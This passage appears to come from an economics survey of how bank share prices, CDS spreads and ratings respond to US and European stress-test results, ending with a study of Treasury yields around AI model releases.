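Georgescu and colleagues also found some evidence that the results affected governments' borrowing costs. A likely reason is that a government may have to rescue a failing bank, so bad news about a country's banks is also bad news for holders of its government bonds.

Georgescu and colleagues found that the average share return when the results were published was negative but not significant in 2014, and positive and significant in 2016, according to a table in *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance* (Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues, 2020). Shares of weaker banks can react more strongly whether the average return is positive or negative.

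Durrani, Ongena and Ponte Marques (2022), in *The certification role of the EU-wide stress testing exercises*, studied the tests of 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2021, with an average of 37 listed banks in each round. They regressed each bank's abnormal return on its CET1 ratio at the end of the adverse scenario, controlling for size and leverage. A ratio one percentage point higher was associated with an abnormal return 0.34 percentage points higher. The event window was two days, according to an ECB (2022) bulletin article on the same work.

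As a check, Durrani and colleagues also plotted the banks' results against their returns on the day before publication. The relationship was weak and not significant on that day, but significant on the day after publication in all four rounds. If shares in well-capitalized banks had been doing better at the time anyway, the pattern should have appeared on both days.

### Volatility and the claim of certification

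Durrani and colleagues also asked whether the results made share prices less volatile. They used a GARCH model, in which a stock's expected variance today depends on its recent price swings, and let both the average return and the variance shift in the days around the release. Their version also accounts for the bank's debt. When the share price falls, the bank has less equity for the same debt, which makes its shares more volatile even if investors are no less certain about the bank.

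They divided the banks in each round into thirds by stressed CET1 ratio. In the top third, returns rose by 0.18 percentage points and variance fell by 28 percent. In the bottom third, returns fell by 0.80 points and variance rose by 19 percent. Volatility, the square root of variance, therefore fell by about 15 percent in the top third and rose by about 9 percent in the bottom third. For the median bank, returns fell by 0.25 points and variance by 6 percent.

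Durrani and colleagues also checked the variance results using five-minute share prices. For each day, they squared every five-minute return and added up the squares, a measure called realized variance. If a stock trades for eight and a half hours and typically moves 0.1 percent every five minutes, the 102 squares add up to about 1, which corresponds to a daily volatility of 1 percent. Realized variance also rose at weak banks and fell at strong ones after publication. These data don't show how fast prices reacted, because European results come out when the stock market is closed. The EBA scheduled the 2023 results for 6 p.m. on a Friday (*Stress test 2023*, 2023).

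Durrani and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that stress tests have a "certification role", meaning that they help investors tell good banks from bad ones. The difference of about one percentage point in returns between the top and bottom thirds of banks supports this, but most of it comes from losses at weak banks. Strong banks benefited mainly from steadier share prices, which rose only slightly.

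The study by Durrani and colleagues does not separate resilience from payouts as clearly as the US releases do. A bank's share price could fall because investors expected dilution, even if nobody had changed their mind about the bank's ability to survive. CDS spreads would help distinguish the two, because requiring a bank to sell new shares should narrow its spreads while news of greater risk should widen them, but the study covered only shares.

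### Did European results become less informative?

The ECB measured the size of share-price reactions, whether up or down, at 43 euro-area banks. Reactions were large in 2014, smaller in 2016 and 2018, and larger again in 2020 and 2021. The ECB argues that results had become more predictable by 2018 and that the pandemic then made them valuable again. Reactions were larger at banks with less capital and more bad loans. Flannery and colleagues had similarly found larger reactions at more indebted US banks.

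The rise in 2020 is weak evidence about individual banks' results. The EBA postponed its test that year, and the ECB instead ran a vulnerability analysis and published only combined figures. Bank shares were also unusually volatile during the pandemic, which inflates absolute returns.

Other studies disagree with the ECB about the earlier rounds. In *On the informative value of the EU-wide stress tests*, Moratis and Georgoutsos (2020) judged the 2018 test more informative than the 2016 one, but only for banks in heavily indebted countries and outside the euro area. The ECB may not have seen an increase because its sample left out banks outside the euro area. Gauer found no discernible trend over the five rounds from 2010 to 2018.

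Gauer's thesis also gives evidence that better results don't always bring higher returns. It relates each bank's return to the change in its capital ratio under stress and finds a U shape: banks with very good and very bad results both had unusually high returns. Durrani and colleagues fitted a straight line instead.

The two studies measure a good result differently, which could explain much of the conflict. Suppose one bank's capital ratio falls from 18 percent to 12, while another's falls from 9 percent to 7. The first bank has the worse result by the size of the fall but the better one by the final ratio. If investors care about the final ratio, some banks with the largest falls will have high returns, and a curve plotting returns against the size of the fall will bend upward at that end. If investors had feared even worse results at the weakest banks, relief could have the same effect,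 as it probably did in the United States in 2009. The ends of such a curve also depend on a few extreme banks, and Gauer's samples for single rounds had 33 to 59 banks.

### Passes and failures in twelve tests

Ahnert and colleagues pooled the seven CCAR rounds from 2012 to 2018 with the five EU-wide tests from 2010 to 2018. They sorted banks only by whether they passed or failed. This lets them combine US and European results, but it is cruder than estimating a slope, because a bank that passes by a tenth of a point counts the same as one that passes by five points.

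On the first trading day after each release, passing banks gained an average of 0.50 percent relative to an index of financial companies, and failing banks lost an average of 1.74 percent. The average over all 392 observations was a gain of 0.33 percent, because 361 of them were passes.

The study reports that CDS spreads changed by −52 "basis points" at passing banks and +83 at failing banks, but these figures are approximately percentage changes in the spread. The study's formula takes the logarithm of each day's spread divided by the previous day's, so a change of −52 basis points is a fall of about 0.5 percent of the spread. If the spread was 80 basis points, it fell by 0.4 basis points, and insurance on $10 million of a passing bank's debt became about $400 a year cheaper. If the figure were in ordinary basis points, the usual unit for a CDS spread, the insurance would have become $52,000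 a year cheaper, and the fall would be close to that in the weak banks' spreads in May 2009.

With the units corrected, these effects are of the same order of magnitude as those in Guerrieri and Modugno. The next table shows the main groups, with CDS changes expressed as a percentage of the spread.

| Group | Share return (%) | Change in CDS spread (% of the spread) |
|---|---|---|
| All passing banks | +0.50 | −0.52 |
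| Passing, US tests | +0.55 | −0.41 |
| Passing, EU tests | +0.46 | −0.58 |
| Passing, first time in a test | +0.71 | −0.81 |
| Passing, in an earlier test too | +0.42 | −0.39 |
| All failing banks | −1.74 | +0.83 |
| Failing, US tests, because of capital ratios | −1.71 | +1.34 |
| Failing, US tests, because of planning | −1.96 | +0.65 |

The difference between first-time and repeat tests fits the idea that prices respond to news, since investors know least about a bank that supervisors have never tested. US and European reactions did not differ significantly, although European supervisors published thousands of figures for each bank and the Federal Reserve published only tens. Ahnert and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the differences between the two systems to roughly cancel out. That explanation is hard to test, because any similarity could come from offsetting differences.

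Among the six US banks that fell short on capital, larger shortfalls went with lower share returns (a correlation of −0.33). This is the expected direction, but six banks are too few to tell the correlation from chance.

Ahnert and colleagues also compared tested banks with untested ones. The five banks just above the size threshold in each test gained 0.38 percent on average, while the five just below it gained 0.05 percent. This makes it less likely that other news about large banks caused the gain. The results could still have contained news about banking in general, but these figures would not show it, because subtracting an index of financial companies removes any gain that all banks share.

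### A loss when supervisors announce the test

On the day supervisors announced a test, shares in the banks due to be tested lost an average of 0.21 percent, and the banks' CDS spreads widened by about 0.5 percent. Ahnert and colleagues added the reactions on the announcement and results days and found an average share return of 0.12 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the loss at the announcement cancels out the gain at the results.

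The loss at the announcement is only marginally significant, and only when the US and European tests are combined. It weakens any claim that stress tests made bank shares more valuable on average, but even if it is real, it does not weaken the evidence from individual results. Nobody knew on the announcement day which banks would pass, so a loss shared by all of them does not affect the later difference between banks that passed and banks that failed.

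### When last year's result is a poor guess

Investors can partly predict how a bank's result will differ from last year's, because they see its profits, follow its loan losses and read the scenario months in advance. The surprise in Guerrieri and Modugno's regression therefore includes some changes that investors had predicted. Durrani and colleagues subtract no expectation, so their measure includes everything investors already knew about a bank's strength.

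The effect on the slope is easiest to see in symbols. Let n be the true news and k the part that investors already knew, so that the measured surprise is n + k. Prices respond only to the news:

return = b × n + other movements

If n, k and the other movements are unrelated, a regression on the measured surprise will on average give

estimated slope = b × variance of n / (variance of n + variance of k)

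If information the market already had makes up three quarters of the measure's variance, a true slope of 0.88 will appear as 0.22. A crude estimate of what the market expected therefore tends to make the reaction look too small. The European slope of 0.34 and the US slope of 0.22 are also not comparable, because the two measures mix news with old information in different proportions.

A crude estimate of what investors expected can create a false slope if the part of the result they already knew is related to other news. Suppose investors became nervous about Italy on the Monday after a release. Italian banks already known to be weak would fall further than strong Swedish ones, and the regression would wrongly suggest that investors had rewarded good results. Durrani and colleagues reduced this danger by measuring each bank's return against its own country's stock index. The weak relationship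 on the day before publication is also evidence against a false slope, though that check cannot detect trouble that began over the weekend.

As with the capital gaps of 2009, analysts' forecasts from just before the release would be a better benchmark and give a slope closer to b.

### Too few failures

Ahnert and colleagues count 16 US failures and 41 European ones, but they have share returns for only 31 of them because many of the failing European banks had no listed shares. The 2014 test produced 25 of the 41 European failures, so much of the European evidence on failure comes from one trading day. The average loss of 1.74 percent has a t-statistic of −1.88, so it is compatible with anything from a loss of 3.6 percent to no loss. Ahnert and colleagues report that the difference between failing and passing banks is significant at the 1 percent level.

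Later European tests add little to this evidence. Supervisors set no pass mark in 2016 and 2018, so Ahnert and colleagues applied the 2014 threshold of 5.5 percent. Only Monte dei Paschi fell below it, in 2016. The EBA's *2023 EU-wide stress test results* (2023) likewise describes the test of 70 banks as a tool for supervisors and not a pass-fail exercise. Researchers can still estimate the slope between price moves and test results when no bank fails, because the estimate also uses the difference between a bank that ends the test with a capital ratio of 8 percent and one that ends at 12 percent.

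### Does the reaction last?

If share prices move on a release and then return to their earlier level, the move may have been an overreaction. In *Stock Markets and Stress Test Announcements*, Floros, Karpouzis and Daskalakis (2024) studied European bank shares in the three days around each test announcement and each release of results. They found that shares tended to rise the day before each event and lose some or all of that gain the day after.

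The rise came before the event, when investors had not yet seen the figures, so the later fall is not evidence that the reaction to the results faded. How to interpret the fall depends on which day counts as the event day, because European results come out after trading has ended. If the event day is the release date, the fall came on the first trading day when investors could use the results, and may be their reaction to them. If the event day is the first trading day after the release, the fall came a day later and looks more like a correction.

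The finding also does not conflict with the slopes. A rise and fall shared by all banks changes the average return but not the banks' ranking. It does matter for studies of average returns, because if the window includes the day before, that day's move will partly cancel the move on the day after.

The differences between banks may have faded too. Guerrieri and Modugno measured share returns over one night and Durrani and colleagues over two days, so neither team could see whether the reaction faded within a week. Longer windows contain too much noise to check this. The US share estimate has a t-statistic of about 2.4. Over 20 trading days, the noise in a stock's return is about 4.5 times as large as over one day, so the t-statistic would drop to about 0.5 even if the whole reaction lasted.

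### The rounds since 2021

The US slopes end in 2019 and the European slopes in 2021. The US method cannot continue unchanged because the Federal Reserve stopped publishing DFAST and CCAR results as two separate steps. Since 2020, the results have normally fed into each bank's capital requirement, which limits how much the bank can pay out. A good result is now news about both resilience and dividends.

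The June 2026 release is an exception because the Federal Reserve had frozen the requirements. Regressing share and CDS reactions on those results would again come close to isolating news about resilience, though the sample would have at most 32 banks and only one release date. In Europe, the published results of the 2023 and 2025 tests include detailed figures for 70 and 64 banks, so Durrani and colleagues' regression can be extended to both.

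## Evidence that does not rest on announcement-day prices

A share price can move on a stress-test result that a careful analyst could have forecast, or on one that turns out to be wrong. Release-day prices alone are not enough to identify either case, but earlier years' results, analysts' forecasts, credit ratings and banks' later losses can help.

### How closely one year's results track the next

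*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compares the loan losses the Federal Reserve projected for the same 18 banks in 2012, 2013 and 2014. It correlates each bank's projected loss on each type of loan with the previous year's figure. A correlation of 1 would mean the two years' figures lie exactly on a rising straight line. For losses measured in dollars, the correlation was 0.96 from 2012 to 2013 and 0.99 from 2013 to 2014.

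Bank size accounts for much of the correlation between one year's projected dollar losses and the next's. JPMorgan Chase will lose more dollars on credit cards than a regional lender in almost any recession, so dollar losses would correlate closely even if the Federal Reserve changed its view every year of which banks were risky. Loss rates, which divide the projected loss by the amount lent, remove the effect of size.

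| Correlation of loss rates | 2012 to 2013 | 2013 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Business loans | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Other consumer loans | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Other loans | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| All types pooled | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| All types pooled, without one outlier | 0.84 | 0.90 |

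The outlier is Goldman Sachs's small portfolio of business loans, for which the Federal Reserve projected a loss rate of 49.8 percent in 2013. Every correlation in the table is higher for the second pair of years. Glasserman and Tangirala concluded that the results were becoming more predictable and therefore arguably less informative. Two pairs of years are weak evidence of a trend, but the correlations are high. They also tried forecasting loss rates from banks' actual loan losses, share returns and volatility, but none of these added much predictive power beyond the previous year's rate.

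The 2014 release also included a milder scenario. Glasserman and Tangirala plotted each bank's loss rates in one scenario against those in the other, and the points fell almost on a straight line, with an average R-squared of 0.96 across 30 banks. The results were this similar even though each scenario specified 252 numbers (28 economic variables over nine quarters), so the two could have hurt banks in quite different ways. An investor who had seen one set of figures would have learned little from the other.

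Outsiders can also estimate stress losses without the supervisor's earlier results. Acharya, Engle and Pierret found in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* that the losses in US and European tests compare well with estimates from a simple method using only public market data. European rankings persist too, though less strongly. Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025) report in *Gaming the Test?* that 40 to 50 percent of the banks in the worst quarter of one EU-wide test stayed there in the next, compared with 25 percent by chance.

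### Why a predictable result can still move a price

A correlation misses changes that affect every bank alike. If all 18 banks' projected losses doubled, their correlation with the previous year's losses would be 1, yet every result would surprise investors. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2014, after the Federal Reserve changed the market shock it applies to trading portfolios. Six banks had faced that part of the test in every round since 2012. Their trading losses still tracked the previous year's closely, with an R-squared of 0.87, but were about $2 billion higher per bank than the earlier relationship implied.

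Even a high correlation leaves sizeable differences between banks. The typical error of a forecast based on last year's figure is

forecast error = standard deviation × √(1 − correlation²)

Loss rates in 2014 had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. A prediction with a correlation of 0.9 with those rates would have a typical error of 2.6 × √0.19, or 1.1 points. If the hypothetical bank Northfield has $200 billion of loans and $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, that error equals $2.3 billion, or 1.1 points of its capital ratio. Guerrieri and Modugno linked a surprise of about that size to a 0.22 percent change in the share price.

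The Federal Reserve also announces more than loan losses. In March 2014 it objected to Citigroup's capital plan because of weaknesses in the bank's internal processes, and nobody could have forecast that objection from the previous year's losses.

Glasserman and Tangirala looked for a price reaction to the 2014 DFAST results and found none. The correlation between banks' abnormal returns and their loss rates was 0.12. It was 0.29 when they used only the part of the loss rate that a simple forecast had missed, although unexpected losses should lower share prices and so make the correlation negative. With only 17 listed banks, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The Citigroup objection cannot have distorted the result, although they warned that it had come out at the same time, because Flannery and colleagues date the CCAR release to 26 March, six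 days after the DFAST results. Still, one day's returns at 17 banks are weak evidence against the larger absolute returns and heavier trading found across the later US rounds.

### Forecasting a pass or a failure

Ahnert and colleagues tried to forecast which banks would pass, using only what investors knew the day after supervisors announced a test. Three of their six variables helped: how far the bank's capital ratio exceeded the required minimum, how large its bad loans were relative to its capital, and how its shares had reacted to the announcement. They fitted the model to the first two rounds in each region and applied it to the later ones, where it correctly predicted 139 of 142 passes and 6 of 8 failures.

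Those totals overstate the model's skill because nearly all banks pass. Predicting a pass every time would have been right in 142 of 150 cases, compared with the model's 145. The model's predictions of failure are more impressive, since six of the nine were correct even though only about one bank in 19 failed.

Some investors apparently made similar forecasts. Between the announcement and the results, short positions, which gain value when a share price falls, rose by about 27 percent at the US banks that Ahnert and colleagues' model marked as likely to fail. They did not rise significantly at other banks.

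A trader who used the early-round model to buy banks that were likely to pass and sell those that were likely to fail would have earned an average of 0.49 percent on the release day, before trading costs. The profit is significant only at the 10 percent level. If it is real, some of what the model could predict was still news to the market.

Well-informed investors can also be surprised, because a forecast is a probability. Suppose Northfield's shares are worth 2 percent less if it fails than if it passes, and investors put the chance of failure at 10 percent. The price is then 0.2 percent below its value after a pass, so a pass raises it by 0.2 percent and a failure lowers it by 1.8 percent. Investors who predict most results correctly will therefore still react sharply to the few failures.

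### What the Federal Reserve's proposals would leave for release day

Glasserman and Tangirala worried that banks would shape their portfolios around a familiar test and take on new risks that are harder to detect, so they suggested more varied scenarios to make the tests less predictable. The Federal Reserve has since moved toward more predictability. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two consecutive years when setting capital requirements, so that the requirements would change less from year to year. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models and scenarios for public comment.

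Averaging each bank's results over two years would spread out the effect of a surprise on its capital requirement, which normally depends on how far its capital ratio falls in the test. Suppose investors expect Northfield's ratio to fall by 4 points, as it did last year, and it falls by 5. Without averaging, the requirement is one point higher than expected for one year. With averaging, it is half a point higher than expected for two years, because this year's result counts in two averages. The total effect on payouts is similar. Investors would still learn just as much about Northfield's resilience, provided that the Federal Reserve kept publishing each year's figures.

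Publishing the models would probably further reduce the amount of new information on release day. With the equations, the scenario and a bank's public accounts, analysts could estimate much of the result months ahead. They would still lack the detailed loan records that banks give supervisors in confidence, so the remaining new information would come mainly from those records. Banks have their own records and could calculate their results early.

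Event studies would then need to cover the days when the Federal Reserve publishes its models and scenarios. Researchers have already found reactions to the publication of methods in the 2009 US test and the 2011 European one. If release-day reactions shrink after the change, investors may have learned just as much from the test, but earlier.

### Whether official figures displace private research

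In 2014 Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra set out several ways in which publishing stress-test results could do harm, including by discouraging private research. Suppose a hedge fund spends $1 million a year studying a bank's loans and earns $1.5 million by trading on what it finds. If the supervisor publishes much of the same information, the trading profit might fall to $600,000, and the fund would stop its research. The fund may also have been studying dangers outside the supervisor's scenario, and nobody would then look for them. Share prices would contain less independent information, and supervisors use those prices to check their own judgment.

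Ellahie found evidence that better-informed traders lost some of their advantage after the 2011 European test, which fits the first step of this argument. To see whether research then declined, Flannery and colleagues examined stock analysts' quarterly earnings forecasts from 2006 to early 2015 for US banks with more than $10 billion in assets. They compared tested banks with other large banks before and after disclosure began, controlling for size and recent performance.

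The banks in the 2009 test gained about four more analysts each than other large banks did. Coverage of large banks grew overall, so the average tested bank had six or seven more analysts than before. Banks that joined the test in 2014 gained about one more analyst than the others, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. The size of analysts' forecast errors and the spread of their forecasts did not change significantly at tested banks relative to the others.

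These results are evidence against a general retreat from research, but they are weaker evidence about the particular research the hedge fund abandoned. Analysts were forecasting earnings a few quarters ahead in mostly calm years, while a stress test estimates losses in a deep recession. If analysts had stopped studying those losses and copied the supervisor's figures, their earnings forecasts might have been just as accurate. The extra coverage could also be due to the crisis, which gave investors new reasons to follow the largest banks.

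Goldstein and Sapra also worried that disclosure could disrupt lending between banks. When banks do not know which of them are weak, they may all lend to one another, which insures each of them against a sudden shortage of cash. A published list of weak banks could end that arrangement. Flannery and colleagues found no sign of this. Short-term borrowing from other institutions rose at the longest-tested banks relative to the rest, and it did not fall significantly at banks that did badly in a test. But few banks were in trouble at the time, and the Federal Reserve had supplied the system with abundant cash, so banks had little need of such insurance.

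Another concern was that managers would lend where the supervisor's models were lenient, even if better loans were available elsewhere. Flannery and colleagues checked whether a bank's lending grew more slowly in categories where the Federal Reserve projected larger losses than the bank itself did. They found no consistent pattern. Their data covered only broad categories, so they could not see whether banks had switched to riskier borrowers within a category.

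### Whether rating agencies come to agree

If a test makes banks easier to judge, credit rating agencies should disagree less about them afterwards. Abad, Robles and Alonso Orts (2023), in *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks*, studied the tests of 2009 to 2019 and found that disagreement fell after the US results. Disagreement fell most about systemically important banks that had a lot of debt and failed the test. The effect was weaker in the European Union.

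An earlier master's thesis on the same question, *Impacto de los tests de estrés en la opacidad informativa* (Alonso Orts, 2021), converts ratings to a 58-point scale on which one step, such as from A to A−, is worth 3 points. A warning that a rating may soon change moves the score by a smaller amount. The simplest measure of disagreement between agencies is the highest rating minus the lowest. If one agency rates a bank A and another BBB+, the difference is 6 points, or two rating steps.

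The thesis compares disagreement on the day before the results with disagreement after the next rating change. In its fullest US regression, disagreement about failing banks fell by 1.2 points, or a little under half a rating step, relative to untested banks. For banks that passed, the change was close to zero. This is plausible because a failure gives agencies more to reconsider than an expected pass does.

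The underlying data are limited, though. In 104 of the 117 US cases involving a tested bank, the simple measure did not change. It rose in eight cases and fell in five, and a single case accounts for half of the total fall. The average change was zero. Disagreement rose slightly among untested banks, which makes the tested banks look better by comparison. The next rating change could also come long after the test and for some other reason.

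The thesis found no clear effect in Europe, but that result is in doubt because the thesis misdates the results of two of the five European tests. It dates the 2010 results to 18 June instead of 23 July, and the 2014 results to July 2016 instead of October 2014. If the calculations used those dates, they measured the wrong period for both tests.

More agreement would not prove that the agencies knew more, because they might all have adopted the supervisor's view, which could be wrong. Checking that view requires data on the banks' later losses.

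### Comparing projected losses with actual ones

The recession imagined in a stress test almost never happens, so nobody can simply compare a bank's projected losses with its real ones. *Back-testing European stress tests* (Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon, 2017) gets around this for the 2014 EU-wide test, which gave each bank's projected loss rates in a baseline and an adverse scenario, for each of three years and each main country where it lent. The paper uses these figures to estimate how strongly a bank's losses respond to the economy. It then applies those estimates to what the economy actually did and compares the predicted losses with those the banks reported.

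Their equation for each type of loan is

log(loss rate / (1 − loss rate)) = a + b × c × y

Here y summarizes growth, inflation and the change in unemployment in one country, and higher values mean a stronger economy. The constant a and the sensitivity b are specific to each bank. The term c is specific to each country, because laws on bankruptcy and repossession affect how much a lender recovers. The logarithm keeps predicted loss rates between 0 and 100 percent.

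Suppose a bank projected a loss rate of 1 percent in the baseline scenario, where y is 1, and 3 percent in the adverse scenario, where y is −3. If the actual value of y is −1, halfway between those two values, the equation predicts a loss rate of about 1.7 percent. An actual loss rate of 2.5 percent would suggest that the bank had understated its exposure.

Camara and colleagues found that these predictions were unbiased across all the banks, and for large and small banks separately. The scenarios did not favor countries with fragile banking systems, but the banks' models differed by country. Banks in weaker banking systems tended to underpredict their losses and banks in stronger ones tended to overpredict theirs, so the errors offset each other in the European average. The underprediction is a serious flaw in a test meant to find weak banks, because it made the figures too optimistic where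 investors most needed accurate ones.

Camara and colleagues also used share prices, but on days when governments published economic data. When a growth figure differed from economists' consensus forecast, they calculated how much the difference should change each bank's expected losses relative to its capital. Differences in banks' share returns matched these predictions. Investors therefore seem to have shared the test's implied estimates of banks' exposures, though the researchers could not tell whether investors had learned about the exposures from the test or already knew about them.

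The backtest is the best evidence here that the published figures were informative about real losses. It cannot show that they would hold in a severe recession, because it relies on real conditions that were much milder than the adverse scenario. It also covers only loan losses, and a bank whose loan losses match the prediction can still fail because its bonds lose value or because nobody will lend to it.

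Camara and colleagues judged the 2011 test to be lower in quality than the 2014 test. They relate this to a theory that supervisors can be more candid when public money is available to support weak banks, because bad news is then less likely to start a run. Europe had made some progress toward a common backstop by 2014. But the 2014 round also included a review of banks' existing loans and quality checks by the European Central Bank, and either could have improved the quality of the figures without a backstop.

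### A pass in July and a rescue in December

Allied Irish Banks passed the European test in July 2010. Ireland asked for an international rescue in November, and in December its government took control of the bank. A rescue alone does not prove a test wrong, since the economy may turn out worse than the test's scenario, but the euro area's economy did better. The bank's losses came from Ireland's property collapse, which was already well under way when supervisors ran the test.

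The tested banks' shares had nevertheless risen strongly on average after the results. A release can therefore raise share prices across the industry even when it passes a bank five months from nationalization, though the average does not show how investors valued that bank, Allied Irish Banks. Judged by the price reaction alone, the 2010 test would look more useful than the 2011 one, when bank shares hardly moved on average. Ahnert and colleagues attribute the weak response in 2011 to the credibility supervisors lost when the 2010 test missed the troubled Irish lenders.

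A capital ratio can also leave out a bank's most important risk. Ahnert and colleagues note that European banks' euro-denominated government bonds have a risk weight of zero, whichever government issued them. For example, a bank might have €10 billion of capital, €100 billion of ordinary loans with a risk weight of 100 percent, and €50 billion of Greek bonds. Its capital ratio is 10 percent, the same as if it had no Greek bonds. If the bonds lose half their value, the bank loses €25 billion, two and a half times its capital.

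Dexia passed its stress test in July 2011 but had failed by October, partly because it could no longer borrow enough to finance its long-term assets. The Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to rescue it. The test had measured its capital but not how long it could survive without new loans.

### Better ratios just before the test

Banks know roughly when supervisors will take the balance-sheet figures that a stress test starts from, so they can make themselves look safer for that date. Barbieri and colleagues looked for this window-dressing around the EU-wide tests of 2021 and 2023, which included 79 and 95 of the banks in their data, respectively. They compared these banks with untested ones that had similar business models and capital ratios.

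In the quarter before a test, the tested banks' CET1 ratios rose by 20 basis points relative to the comparison group. The rise was 2 percentage points among the 25 percent of banks that went on to do worst in the test, while the ratios of the best 25 percent did not change significantly. Banks raised their ratios mainly by cutting risk-weighted assets by about 5 percent, and did not raise new capital. A cut of that size would lift a ratio of 15 percent by only 0.8 points, so the weakest banks must have done considerably more. The improvement faded during the test and was larger than the usual year-end tidying of accounts, which suggests the adjustment was temporary.

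The comparison is imperfect because the tested banks were still about 18 times as large as the untested ones after matching. Large banks can sell or hedge assets more easily, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to the test. However, a general difference between large and small banks would not easily explain why the effect appeared at the weakest tested banks but not at the strongest.

A bank can improve its test result by window-dressing, which means cutting its risks temporarily before the test. Suppose a bank has €30 billion of capital and €200 billion of risk-weighted assets and loses €10 billion in the test, which leaves it with a capital ratio of 10 percent. If it first cuts its risk-weighted assets to €190 billion and loses the same amount, its final ratio is about 10.5 percent. Durrani and colleagues estimate that a final ratio half a percentage point higher was associated with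 a share return about 0.2 percentage points higher. If the bank then takes its risks back, investors have paid more for its shares because of a reduction in risk that didn't last.

Some banks prepare for a test by raising capital, which makes them safer. Ahnert and colleagues found that 18 percent of the banks their model marked as likely to fail announced capital increases in the 180 days before the results, compared with 8 percent of those likely to pass. Capital raised after the test was announced could not improve the result, because supervisors had already fixed the balance sheet for the test. The published figures therefore understated those banks' strength, whereas window-dressing makes figures overstate it.

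European banks can also improve their results by changing the models they use to project their own losses. Niepmann and Stebunovs, in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, applied the backtest's method to the 2014 and 2016 tests and separated the effect of new scenarios from that of new models. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the 2016 scenarios with unchanged models. For example, a bank whose projected losses would have risen from €10 billion to €14 billion under its old model might have changed the model and reported €11 billion.

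These model changes also help explain why the market's response to the 2016 results differed between banks. Some investors may have accepted the lower projected losses, while others may have noticed the model change and discounted them. Either way, regressing returns on the published results would mix news about the banks' loans with news about how the banks chose to model them.

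## Whether markets react to disclosures about AI systems

AI developers usually publish a system card with each new model, which reports the model's capabilities, safety tests and risks. Some of the tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems. Economists have measured how markets respond to new models, but the model and its test results are released together, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of the system card.

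### Bond yields around 30 model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The July 2026 version covers the period from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to December 2025. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025.

Share price reactions to AI disclosures are hard to interpret because share prices depend both on a company's future profits and on how much investors value future money. A Treasury bond pays a fixed sum, so its price depends mainly on the second. If investors expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, and yields should rise. Yields should also rise if investors fear that AI will kill them, since they would have no use for their savings. If AI only makes the future harder to predict, people should save more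 as a precaution, and yields should fall.

The study uses yields on zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment at maturity. It covers ordinary Treasuries of 1 to 30 years and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) of 2 to 20 years. Yields fell around the releases. The average drop exceeded 10 basis points at some maturities and lasted at least 30 trading days (about six weeks) after the release. A 10-basis-point drop raises the price of a ten-year zero-coupon bond by about 1 percent.

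The releases come so close together that their event windows overlap. Each window covers 31 trading days, including 15 on each side of the release, so the 16 windows of 2025 total 496 trading days in a year that has about 250. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimate one effect for each day of the window and assume that the effects of different releases add up. If a day is three days after one release and ten days before another, its predicted yield change is the sum of those two effects. The total change in the yield is the sum of the daily effects across the window, much as a CAR is the sum of abnormal returns.

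### Three tests for a small sample

Thirty dates are too few for the usual statistical formulas, so the study uses three tests that remain valid in small samples. One of these, a permutation test, draws 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as there were real releases, and counts how often the yield change around the random dates is as extreme as the change around the real ones. It assumes that developers' choice of release dates within a year was effectively random.

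The time-shift test instead assumes that yields behave the same way throughout the period. It keeps the release dates fixed and slides the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Because it needs data from well after the last release, it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

The third test uses predictions by users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, about when a general AI system that meets certain criteria will first exist. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, the median forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi treat a move to an earlier date as good news about the pace of AI progress. They rank the releases by their change in forecast date and by their change in yield, then correlate the two rankings.

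The table gives p-values, each the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. The p-values are adjusted because the study tests many maturities at once.

| Releases and test | 15 trading days each side | 30 trading days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news about progress, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
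| Good news about progress, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news about progress, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Bad news about progress, time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All releases, rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases. In the shorter window, the rank correlation between the change in yield and the change in forecast date was 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, so yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by more. The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and weak for the longer one.

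Yields did not rise around the bad-news releases, which is odd if investors simply dislike or welcome fast progress. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases contained some good news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will arrive before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the good-news ones.

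The result keeps the same direction when any one, two or three releases are left out, though leaving out certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. It also holds after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. An earlier version of the study, described in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, found similar falls in yields around 15 releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the good-news releases of 2025, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

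The timing is harder to explain, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders see models early, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 only a week ahead, which is too late to explain a fall that starts two or three weeks before release. Rumors might explain it, or other news in the same windows may have lowered yields. Gauer's estimates for the 2011 European stress test raise the same difficulty, since bank shares fell before the results came out.

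### What the yields cannot separate

Andrews and Farboodi interpret the falls with a simple economic model in which, approximately,

change in long-run yield = γ × change in expected growth + change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome

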